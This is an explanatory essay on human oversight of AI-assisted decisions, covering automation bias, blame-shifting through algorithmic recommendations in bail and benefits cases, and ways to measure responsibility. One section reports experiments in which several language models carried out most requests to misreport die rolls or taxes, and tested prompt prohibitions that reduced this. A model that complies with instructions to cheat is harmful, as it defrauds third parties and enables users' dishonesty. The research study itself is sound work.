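Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a random fraction of tasks and pays a bonus to workers who correct it. The reward for checking then depends on the number of planted errors, so it does not shrink as the AI improves. If 5 percent of Ruth's queue consisted of planted errors and she earned €100 for each one she caught, the agency would pay an average of €5 per claim, and checking would be worthwhile for her at any AI error rate. The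 agency would have to use invented or already settled claims, so that nobody really lost a payment, and make sure the officers could not recognise them. Yin and colleagues mainly discuss people who label data, and a convincing fake medical file is harder to produce than a mislabelled photograph.

The model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person may rationally accept an AI's answer even when she would be more accurate herself, because the improvement is not worth the effort. The paper proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds, also in a model, that the loss from people's reduced effort can outweigh the AI's direct contribution when the AI is unreliable. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge how capable the AI is. Such misjudgment seems realistic for Ruth, who has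 probably never seen an error rate for her system.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

These are mathematical models, and real people may not weigh their effort so precisely. In an earlier working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. He paid them their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy, to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers.

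Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters a nearly perfect AI, one that was about 85 percent accurate, one that was about 75 percent accurate, or none, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and he analysed the other 32.

Recruiters followed the 85 percent AI on about 74 percent of applications and the 75 percent AI on about 53 percent. They spent roughly 19 seconds on each application with the better system and 30 seconds with the worse one. Recruiters with no AI spent about 20 seconds, so the better system hardly reduced the time they took, while the worse one increased it. The difference between the two systems is therefore weak evidence of the loss of effort that Athey and colleagues predicted. The number of parts of an application that recruiters clicked on barely varied.

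The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters made the right decision 72.3 percent of the time with no AI, 74.4 percent with the better AI and 75.4 percent with the worse AI. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.5). A ten-point measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence showed a clearer advantage for the worse AI, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. Dell'Acqua's claim that better AI made recruiters less accurate rests mostly on this second measure.

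Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, suspects that the accuracy result would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result for time. He notes that the two groups read different descriptions of the AI as well as different percentages. One description, for example, said it had performed "very well" and the other only "well", so the wording may have produced the effect. He also points out that the better AI would have scored 85 percent by itself, while the recruiters who used it scored 74 percent. Because their interventions made the results worse, he would remove them from simple prediction tasks like this one.

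That is good advice for guessing someone's mathematical ability from a few lines of survey data that the engineers also used to build the AI. The benefits officer, by contrast, can open a doctor's letter that the system misread. But if her checks turned out to be as poor as the recruiters', the agency should stop asking for them, and there would be no point in penalising her for skipping them.

### Dishonesty through a machine

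In the checking example, a small amount of conscience achieved what the agency's penalties could not. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives some reason to fear that conscience weakens when people act through a machine. The paper reports 13 experiments in four main studies. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

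Most of the experiments used a die-roll task. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents for a 6, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents to an honest participant and 60 cents to someone who reported ten sixes.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do so in one of three ways.

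| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them herself | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Trained the machine on honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second study had 801 participants. About a quarter again had to report the rolls themselves, and the other 596 could choose whether to use the machine. About half of them used it, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

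Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable cheating feels. A participant who tells the machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2 has to spell out the lie, while one who uses the dial can ask for profit without specifying how to get it. But honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness cannot be the whole explanation.

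Ruth does not instruct the marking system, so these results bear more directly on the manager who sets it up. If the software has a slider between "accuracy" and "savings", he can move it towards "savings" and cause more wrongful cuts without telling anyone to cut a valid claim. The experiments also tested lying for money, and a person who would never lie might still fail to open a file.

In the third study, which tested large language models, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. According to the Max Planck Institute, GPT-4 carried out 93 percent of the requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 42 percent, even though they could earn a bonus for obeying.

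The fourth study repeated this with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay 35 percent to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 83 percent of the income on average, against 85 percent for human agents. When told to declare nothing, humans obeyed 26 percent of the time and machines 61 percent. About 35 percent of each kind of agent declared everything despite this instruction. Most of the difference came from humans declaring part of the income, which machines rarely did.

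Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from complying with requests to cheat. With no added warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 percent. The researchers added a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put the message either in the system-wide background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the messages, but the three newer models still mostly cheated unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. In the tax task, all three messages worked well at the end of the request for every model except Llama.

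Such a prohibition is hard to use widely, because someone has to foresee each form of dishonesty and write a rule against it. All four models are old, and current ones may comply less often. The findings of the first two studies will probably stay relevant longer, since they measured what people asked for and used only simple algorithms to carry it out. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know how the machine would interpret their instructions. They also recommend letting people do the task themselves, which 74 percent of participants in each of the last two studies said they would prefer in future.

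### How much a model can do by refusing

If the models had refused every dishonest instruction, the participants' intentions would have done no damage. The best reason to rely partly on models is that their refusals don't depend on the user's conscience or on the chance that someone will trace the error, and a developer can build them in for millions of users at once.

Boeglin would base this behaviour on law. He argues that statutes and court decisions already answer questions about authority, loyalty and the meaning of instructions in detail, and in a form that machines can learn from. Under his proposal, the hotel-booking assistant would not blackmail a hotelier to get a cheaper room, even if its user did not object. He builds on earlier work, including a 2025 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to design AI agents that obey human laws. A law-following model would presumably refuse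 to help with real tax evasion. In the benefits office, it might refuse to send a letter claiming that a review had taken place when nobody had opened the file. Ruth would then have to open the file, but she could still avoid reading it.

This approach is weak because lawful and unlawful requests often look the same. Stopping a payment is lawful if the claimant is ineligible and unlawful if he is entitled to the money. In the 4 percent of cases where the mark is wrong, the system has already classified an entitled claimant as ineligible, so a rule against unlawful cuts would not stop the cut. These are the cases where Ruth's check is needed. The models in the die-roll experiments could compare their instructions with the true rolls, but a benefits system has no such list of who is really entitled.

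A model would also need information about the user's duties and whether she had fulfilled them. The agency might require officers to call a claimant before stopping a payment that depends on a psychiatric assessment. A general-purpose model may have no access to that rule, and it cannot determine whether Ruth made the call unless someone records it. Some carelessness may not be illegal. Boeglin lists the incompleteness of law among the likely objections to his proposal.

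One way to handle this uncertainty is to return the decision to the user. Boeglin notes that ChatGPT asks for permission before it takes consequential actions, which he considers sensible for now but unworkable in the long run. In the benefits office, Ruth would have one more button to press, and she could press it without reading anything.

A model could probably do more by making checks easier. If Ruth's screen showed the latest medical letter beside each mark, comparing the two might take effort she values at only thirty cents. With 4 percent of marks wrong and 2 percent of errors traced, a check saves her forty cents on average, so she would do it. If the error rate then fell to 1 percent, a check would save her only ten cents, and she would stop.

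## How following a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

The earlier calculation assumed that Ruth would face the same €500 penalty for a traced error whatever the system had advised. In practice she would probably point out that the system had marked the claim, and her manager might halve the penalty. A decision-maker has cover when following a recommendation protects her from blame. If cover reduces Ruth's penalty to €250 and the error rate is 4 percent, the agency has to trace half of all errors, rather than a quarter, to make a €5 check worthwhile for her.

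Protection from blame also affects what she does after she has checked. Suppose she reads a marked file, thinks the claimant is probably entitled to his payment, and leaves it in place. If she is wrong, an auditor will see that she overrode the system's warning. So she may stop the payment even though she disagrees with the mark.

### A judge's threshold for detention

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, the algorithm's designer and the decision-maker want the same decisions, except that the decision-maker suffers an extra loss if she overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. One of their main examples is a judge deciding whether to release or jail a defendant before trial.

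Suppose the loss from a wrongful detention (jailing someone who would have caused no trouble) is 1, and the loss from a wrongful release (after which the defendant commits a crime or misses his court date) is 3. If the risk of trouble is *p*, the average loss is 3*p* from releasing the defendant and 1 − *p* from detaining him. The two are equal when *p* is 25 percent, so a judge who cares only about these losses detains anyone above that level of risk.

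If the algorithm recommends release and the judge loses 1 more for a wrongful detention against that advice, she compares 3*p* with 2(1 − *p*), and her threshold rises to 40 percent. If it recommends detention and she loses 2 more for a wrongful release against that advice, she compares 5*p* with 1 − *p*, and her threshold falls to about 17 percent.

| Recommendation | Judge's cost for a wrongful detention | Judge's cost for a wrongful release | She detains if the risk is above |
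|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Release | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Detain | 1 | 5 | About 17% |

A judge should give a recommendation some weight, because the algorithm may have detected a pattern she could not see. She might put a defendant's risk at 15 percent after the hearing and reasonably raise it to 20 percent when she learns that the algorithm recommends detention. At 20 percent she should still release him, since release costs the public 0.6 on average and detention costs 0.8. But release now costs *her* 1.0 on average, so she detains him.

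The opposite mistake happens when the algorithm recommends release and the judge, after taking that into account, puts the defendant's risk at 35 percent. Detention would be better for the public, with an expected harm of 0.65 against 1.05 for release. She releases him anyway, because a wrongful detention would count double against her.

Following a recommendation protects a judge from some of the blame for a mistake. This makes no difference when she is certain, because she doesn't expect to be wrong. It matters most when she is in doubt. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more as the extra loss from a mistaken override grows, and that if this loss is large enough, they override only when they are sure. This wastes what the judge has learned in the courtroom, which was the reason for giving the decision to a person.

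They also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none. Suppose a judge has 100 defendants and correctly judges that half pose a 10 percent risk of causing trouble and half a 60 percent risk. Releasing someone who causes trouble costs 3, and detaining someone harmless costs 1. On her own, she releases the low-risk half, of whom five cause trouble, and detains the rest, of whom 20 would have been harmless, for a total cost of 35. Now suppose the court gives her recommendations made by tossing a coin, and each mistake she makes by going against the coin costs her an extra 7. Even though she knows the coin is worthless, following it is always her safer choice, so she follows it in every case and the total cost rises to 85.

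### Where the extra cost comes from

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that bad outcomes attract audits, and that auditors are harder on people who departed from a recommendation. A doctor defending a malpractice claim has to show that she did not deviate from accepted practice, which is easier if software recommended what she did. This leaves aside how jurors actually judge such doctors. A manager who hired a poor employee can explain the decision more easily if every test result was favourable than if one was unfavourable.

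The extra cost probably differs between the two kinds of override. If a judge releases someone against advice and he commits a robbery, everybody can see the mistake, but if she jails him against advice, nobody can see what he would have done outside. Similarly, an employer can't see how a rejected job applicant would have performed. The third row of the table is therefore probably more realistic than the second.

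The model also works without fear of blame. Psychologists have found that people often feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure losses. A judge who would have avoided an error by following the algorithm may therefore feel that error more strongly, even if nobody will ask about it. If she counts such losses double, her thresholds in the example become 40 percent and about 14 percent. She then behaves much like a judge who fears an audit, but abolishing the audit would not change her behaviour.

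One remedy is to recommend less. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm's best advice is not always the decision it would make alone. In their simplest example, the algorithm and the judge each see half of the relevant information. With the invented costs of 1 and 3, an algorithm deciding alone would release only the quarter of defendants who look safest to it. When it advises a judge, it should recommend release for half of all defendants, because an even split gives her the most information to combine with her own. If she is also afraid to override a "detain" recommendation, the algorithm should give that recommendation even less often.

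They also propose letting the algorithm answer "don't know", or withhold its score, in middling cases. The judge then has no recommendation to use as cover or to go against. They prove that if the algorithm does this in the right cases, the judge and algorithm together do at least as well as either would alone. The proof assumes that withholding a recommendation has no drawback of its own and that the designer knows a good deal about the judge. A benefits agency might find the second condition hard to meet, but it could still remove the mark from claims on which its system does barely better than chance.

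### Bail decisions in Kentucky

It is hard to measure how much a recommendation protects people from blame in real decisions, because most algorithms supply a prediction and a recommendation together. If judges change their decisions, they may simply have learned something about the defendants from the prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a setting where the predictions came before the recommendations.

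In Kentucky, a court officer interviews people soon after arrest and describes each case to a judge by phone. The judge decides within a few minutes whether to demand money bail, which the defendant must post to leave jail. From March 2011, officers scored defendants with a checklist. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Officers told judges only the resulting risk level, which was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

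In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Albright reasoned that if recommendations only convey information, this one should not have changed judges' decisions, since they could already learn the risk level. If it made lenient mistakes less damaging to judges, they should demand money bail less often from the people it covered.

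The state wanted a change. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges released only 32 percent of all defendants without money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the recommendation's cutoff would have had to be a score of 3 instead of 13.

Albright used records of about 131,000 cases to make two comparisons. The first tracked decisions about low-risk and moderate-risk defendants over time, with high-risk defendants as the control group. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent, an increase of about half, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

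The second comparison used defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant who scored 13 is much like one who scored 14, but only the first received the recommendation. After the law, crossing the line from high to moderate risk raised the chance of a lenient decision by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation didn't cause all of that increase, because judges also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and defendants who scored 14 were more likely to have a felony conviction. But the same differences existed before the law, when crossing the line raised the chance by 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation itself, an increase of about 40 percent, since only 16 percent of defendants who scored 14 received a lenient decision.

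The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the measured effect may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. To estimate how many had already used it, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, who received the same recommendation. The gap between the two groups was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a rise of 30 to 40 percent in lenient decisions.

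The range is less exact than it looks, because the 80 percent estimate depends on less than three months of data from before the law. The headline estimate has also fallen over time. Albright's March 2024 version gave an increase of 50 percent for marginal cases. The direction of the result has not changed, though, and it also appears in cases where judges would hardly have needed a checklist to see that the risk was low. Among people arrested for a misdemeanour with no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

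Judges also often departed from the recommendation. Even after the share of decisions without money bail rose 15 points from 31 percent, judges still demanded it from roughly half of the people the recommendation covered. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* found that releases of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 percentage points, when they would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation. The two results are compatible because that report counted everyone who left jail, including those who paid to do so, while Albright counted decisions not to ask for money. If a judge drops a bail demand that the defendant would have paid anyway, only Albright's count goes up.

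### Two ways for a recommendation to give cover

Albright thinks the recommendation moved some of the blame for a bad release from the judge to the legislature. McLaughlin and Spiess's model is slightly different because it adds a penalty for mistakes made against advice, rather than reducing the penalty for mistakes made by following it.

Adding to the cost of mistakes made against a recommendation can produce the same decisions as discounting mistakes made by following it. In the invented example, a "release" recommendation raised the judge's threshold to 40 percent by doubling the cost to her of a wrongful detention. Halving the cost of a wrongful release, from 3 to 1.5, gives the same threshold. In Kentucky the discount is the more plausible explanation, because a judge had little reason to fear being caught in a wrongful detention that nobody could observe.

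Anecdotal evidence suggests that officials can deflect blame by following a rule or recommendation, and can draw more blame by departing from one. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City, after bail reform there, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after his office asked for low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

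A recommendation that shields a judge from blame isn't always harmful. A judge who worries about headlines may treat a wrongful release as 9 times as bad as a wrongful jailing, rather than 3 times, and so jail anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. If following a recommendation relieves her of enough blame that she goes back to 3 times, her threshold returns to 25 percent, where the public would want it. McLaughlin and Spiess's results about waste assume that the judge and the designer weigh errors alike. They allow that when the two don't, following the recommendation more often can improve decisions.

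Kentucky's legislature apparently wanted something like this. It could legitimately set the policy, and voters could blame it for the results. The benefits agency is in a weaker position. If a software company chose how suspicious a claim must look before the system flags it, Ruth's cover shifts the blame to people the claimant cannot question and may never have heard of.

### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

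Albright claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability. They are consistent with several other things as well.

One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. In their survey of earlier experiments, McLaughlin and Spiess cite two that found people follow an algorithm more when they see its advice at the start than when they first make a provisional judgement. A Kentucky judge who heard "the recommendation is no money bail" before thinking about the case might have leaned towards it without considering her reputation.

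Obedience is another possible explanation. The recommendation came from a statute, and a conscientious judge may have changed her decisions because the elected legislature had told her how it wanted her to weigh jail against risk. In that case, she would have learned about public policy from the recommendation, rather than about the defendant.

The third is convenience, since judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation but not for agreeing with it. McLaughlin and Spiess extend their model to this case, where every override carries a small burden, whether or not it proves mistaken. If having to give a reason is a burden of 0.2 for the judge in the invented example, a "release" recommendation raises her threshold from 25 to 30 percent. Giving a reason in Kentucky took only a few seconds, so inconvenience alone probably explains little, but a judge who handles dozens of calls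 might still prefer to avoid it.

These explanations call for different remedies. Asking judges for a provisional decision before they see the recommendation would reduce anchoring, but they could still use the recommendation as cover against blame. Changing whom the public blames would have no effect on a judge who was anchored.

Albright reports two further findings that show advice can influence officials, but not why. When US immigration authorities stopped recommending release for some detainees, releases fell by half, but the risk predictions changed at the same time. In an older study of sentencing guidelines, clerical errors in calculating the recommended sentence affected the sentences that judges imposed. These errors added no information about the offender, so it is hard to explain their effect by the quality of the advice. Judges may have anchored on the recommended number, but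 the effect is equally consistent with judges following the recommendation to protect themselves from blame.

A finding in the 2024 version comes closer to testing whether a recommendation gives judges cover. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. This gap arose mainly because judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright suggested that these judges, who are elected, saw it as weaker political protection in racially mixed places, but the data don't measure how protected any judge felt.

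### Judges close to an election

If people follow recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame, recommendations should have more influence when blame is more likely. Anchoring gives no reason to expect this pattern. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections.

Angelova and colleagues studied 38,953 cases heard between November 2016 and July 2019 by 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of cases, and judges released 67 percent of those defendants anyway. When it recommended release, they released 88 percent. Overall, judges overrode the algorithm in 23 percent of cases, according to the paper's appendix.

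Just before an election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward. Defendants' pretrial misconduct changed little throughout, so the extra detentions produced no clear gain in safety. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

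The timing is strong evidence that judges respond to the prospect of blame. It is weaker evidence that the recommendation protected them from blame, because a frightened judge might jail more high-risk people whether or not an algorithm recommended it. Separating these explanations would require comparing defendants just above and just below the algorithm's cutoff, as Albright did. If only those above it fared worse before an election, the recommendation itself would be responsible, but seventeen judges may be too few to test this.

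Judges can also cite a score to justify a decision it didn't influence. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study based on interviews in four large US criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that eased competing pressures on them, including heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who does this has made up her mind on other grounds and mentions the score when it agrees with her. On paper, her decision looks the same as one that the score changed.

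### Judging the outcome or the process

Psychologists distinguish between judging people by how their decisions turn out (outcome accountability) and judging them by how they reach those decisions (process accountability). A court that fines Ruth for every payment she wrongly stops is using outcome accountability, while a supervisor who asks what she read before stopping a payment is using process accountability.

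Cover usually comes from a poor mixture of outcome and process accountability. The agency looks at a case only because the outcome was bad, and then checks only whether she followed the recommendation. Strict outcome accountability would remove this cover, since the penalty would be the same whether or not she followed it. But it would also punish Maya, who read the whole file and was misled by another man's earnings record, and the judge would still be just as afraid of the one kind of mistake that people can see.

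In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability often fails to improve judgement. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how the decision was made rather than a particular result.

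People tend to agree with their audience when they know its views, and to defend a decision when they learn only after making it that they must explain it. Accountability can even make judgement worse, because people who expect questions sometimes give weight to irrelevant details they would otherwise ignore.

An AI recommendation can easily undermine these conditions. Ruth's manager bought the marking system and praises it in meetings, so when it marks a claim, Ruth has a good idea of what he thinks. If he asks for her reasons only when a claimant appeals, she has already stopped the payment and has a strong motive to justify that decision. A better test would be an unexpected question from someone with no stake in the system, who might equally ask about a payment she left in place.

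In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants worked at a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right. The experimenters counted how often participants failed to notice a problem that the aid had missed, and how often they followed the aid when more reliable information contradicted it. Participants who knew they were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors than participants who were not accountable.

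This is encouraging, because training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. But it doesn't show that process accountability is better than outcome accountability. Accountability for accuracy is a form of outcome accountability, and in the simulator the experimenters always knew the right answer. A bail court never learns what most of the people it detained would have done. The aid was also much simpler than a current language model, which can give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer. And Ruth's quota makes her accountable mainly for speed rather than accuracy.

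Outcomes are a good basis for accountability when someone can observe them promptly for every decision, including the cautious ones. They might work for decisions made with an AI system that reads invoices, if a later audit reveals each error. But when half of the mistakes can't be observed, people who are judged by outcomes learn to favor those mistakes.

### Real care and good paperwork

Process accountability can also give Ruth a stronger incentive to check claims. When the agency traced 2 percent of errors and charged her €500 for each, checking a claim saved her €0.40 on average. Suppose it instead reviews a random 2 percent of all marked claims and charges her €500 for each one she stopped without reading the file. Skipping a check now costs her €10 on average, twice the €5 of effort it saves. Even if the agency halved the penalty, she would have no reason to skip the check.

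The result doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong. The €10 stays the same when the error rate falls from 4 percent to 1 percent, so a better system doesn't make its users more careless. Agreeing with the mark also no longer protects Ruth from blame, because nobody asks whether she agreed with it. But this approach requires a lot of reviewing. With 60 marked claims a day, Ruth would face an average of 1.2 reviews a day, and if a proper review took 20 minutes, someone would spend 24 minutes a day on her work alone.

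This assumes that the reviewer can tell whether she read the file. If opening it and typing "evidence reviewed" satisfies him, she can do that in a few seconds and stop the payment as before. She would then defend the decision by pointing to a completed form instead of the system's mark. That may be worse for the claimant, because the form looks like evidence that somebody read his letters.

A stated reason can mean very little. In Kentucky, a judge who said "flight risk" might have been summarising a careful judgement or just trying to get off the phone. The rule also required a reason only from judges who disagreed with the recommendation. That makes overriding take more effort than agreeing, so people are more likely to follow the recommendation, though many organisations would consider such a rule a sensible safeguard. If the judge in the invented example has to spend 0.2 of effort on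 giving a reason whatever she decides, the effort is the same either way and her threshold goes back to 25 percent.

Written reasons have also become a weaker sign of effort. A language model can draft a paragraph about a medical file, citing the right letter and the right rule, and Ruth could sign it without having read either. The reviewer needs a test that Ruth can pass only by doing the work. He could ask her about the case in person, without the file in front of her, or decide the claim himself before looking at the mark or her decision. He could also use the planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed, which show whether she notices a wrong mark, regardless of how well she writes about it.

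Knowing how a case ended can distort even an honest review. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people who evaluate American judges are supposed to assess their reasoning rather than the results, but often know more about the outcome than the judge did, which may affect their assessment. An agency can reduce the problem by reviewing decisions before any appeal, or by hiding the result from the reviewer. It would then sometimes praise an officer for a careful decision that proved wrong, and discipline one whose decision was careless but proved right. Many managers would find the discipline harder to defend than the praise, particularly to a union.

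A review of this kind shouldn't reward overrides for their own sake, because following a recommendation is often the right decision. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes research in which most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were overruling. If Ruth reads a file, finds that it supports the mark and stops the payment, she has done her job. The reviewer has to find out whether she would have noticed if the file hadn't supported the mark.

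Joan has no access to the medical evidence, so if a reviewer asked what she had read, she would immediately answer "nothing." Holding her accountable for outcomes would mean fining her for each wrong guess without changing her screen. An honest review of her process would trace the problem to the manager who designed it, provided that the reviewer doesn't report to him.

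## How a person's share of responsibility is measured and perceived

An officer's share of responsibility for stopping a payment can mean how much she contributed to the decision, how responsible she feels for it, or how responsible other people hold her. These can differ widely. Joan, who sees only a mark and two buttons, may feel responsible for stopping a payment that she could not have known was valid, and the claimant may blame her as much as he would blame Ruth. Researchers have tried to measure contribution with mathematics, and feelings and blame with experiments.

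### Contribution over many decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a number between 0 and 1 for a person's share in the decisions she makes with an automated system. It measures causal responsibility, not blame. The number depends on how well an outsider could predict her decisions from the system's recommendations. It is 0 if he could always predict them, because she then added nothing of her own, and 1 if the recommendations wouldn't help him at all, because the decisions then came entirely from her.

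Douer and Meyer express this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. When a person makes the final decision after seeing a recommendation, her share is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the decision and Y is the recommendation. H(Z) is the outsider's uncertainty about the decision before he knows the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is his remaining uncertainty once he knows it. The general formula also accounts for everything the system measured and calculated to reach its recommendation. For two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the uncertainty, measured as entropy, is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

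Suppose the benefits agency buys a system that recommends stopping half of all payments and continuing the other half. One officer follows it 95 percent of the time and overrides both kinds of recommendation equally often. She stops half of all payments, so an outsider who doesn't know the recommendation has 1 bit of uncertainty about her decision. Once he knows the recommendation, he can predict her decision correctly 95 percent of the time, which leaves 0.29 bits. Her share of responsibility is therefore 0.29. An officer who follows the system 75 percent of the time has a share of 0.81.

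| How often the officer follows the system | Her share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

Her share is 0.29 even though she departed from only 5 percent of the recommendations, so it shouldn't be read as the percentage of decisions she made. It also depends on which recommendations she departed from. If she had departed only from recommendations to stop a payment, and still followed the system 95 percent of the time overall, her share would be about 0.24.

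Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. They proved that the operator's share of responsibility rises with her own ability to tell targets from harmless objects and falls as the system's ability improves. Her share was often low even though she made the final decision. It was also the same whether she had to approve each attack or could only veto it, because she had the same information in both cases. However, the model ignores time pressure. They concluded that a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because it can give someone formal duties without much influence on what happens.

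### The trouble with counting disagreement

An officer who decides every case by tossing a coin gets the maximum score of 1, because her decisions don't depend on the system's recommendations. An officer who reads every file and finds the system wrong 5 percent of the time gets 0.29, and so does one who reads nothing and rejects 5 percent of recommendations at random to look independent. If the developer improves the system until the careful officer finds it wrong only 1 percent of the time, her score falls to 0.08, even though she works just as hard.

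Her justified agreement adds nothing to her score because the model counts only what she alone contributes. If she would have reached the same decisions from the files without any system, an outsider could predict the outcome equally well from her judgement or from the recommendation, so neither makes a unique contribution. This measure is reasonable for deciding whether a system needs a human reviewer, and Douer and Meyer do offer the model to system designers. It's a poor way to judge whether she did her job. An agency that set its officers a target for this score would give them a reason to disagree with the system at random.

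In the weapons example, Douer and Meyer avoid part of this problem by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the system is and combines its output optimally with her own evidence, so she disagrees with it only when her evidence justifies it. Nobody can assume that about the officers whose decisions appear in an agency's records.

### Contribution to a single decision

An entropy-based measure of responsibility requires data from many decisions, but an inquiry usually concerns only one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning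 that proves correct, given how many warnings are false.

Two measures have been proposed for a person's responsibility when she makes a decision with an AI system. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from her. It compares the probability she would reach from her own evidence, the one she would reach from the system's output, and the one she should reach by combining them. The closer the combined probability is to the one from her own evidence, the larger her share. The other measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and worse ones score less.

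In one example, a system raises an alarm in a setting where one case in five is a real problem. The probability of a real problem would be 72 percent based on the alarm alone and 1 percent based on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two gives 8 percent. She dismisses the alarm, but the problem turns out to be real. Her share of the information is 79 percent, so the decision was largely hers, but it was also fully reasonable and scores 1. Anyone who dismissed the alarm on the same evidence would be wrong 8 percent of the time through no fault of their own.

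This deals with the problem of justified agreement, since an officer who follows good advice for good reasons also scores 1. But the reasonableness score depends on the units used for the gains and losses. In the example, accepting the alarm scores almost 0. Dividing every gain and loss by ten would raise the score to 0.2, even though the choice would be the same.

A more serious difficulty is that the score takes the person's information as given. Ruth knew only that the system had marked the claim, and if 96 percent of marks are right, stopping the payment might look reasonable. Her fault was not opening the file. The score could capture this if opening the file counted as one of her possible actions. In the earlier example, a check was worth €240 to the claimant and cost Ruth €5, so leaving the file closed would score very badly if the claimant's loss counted.

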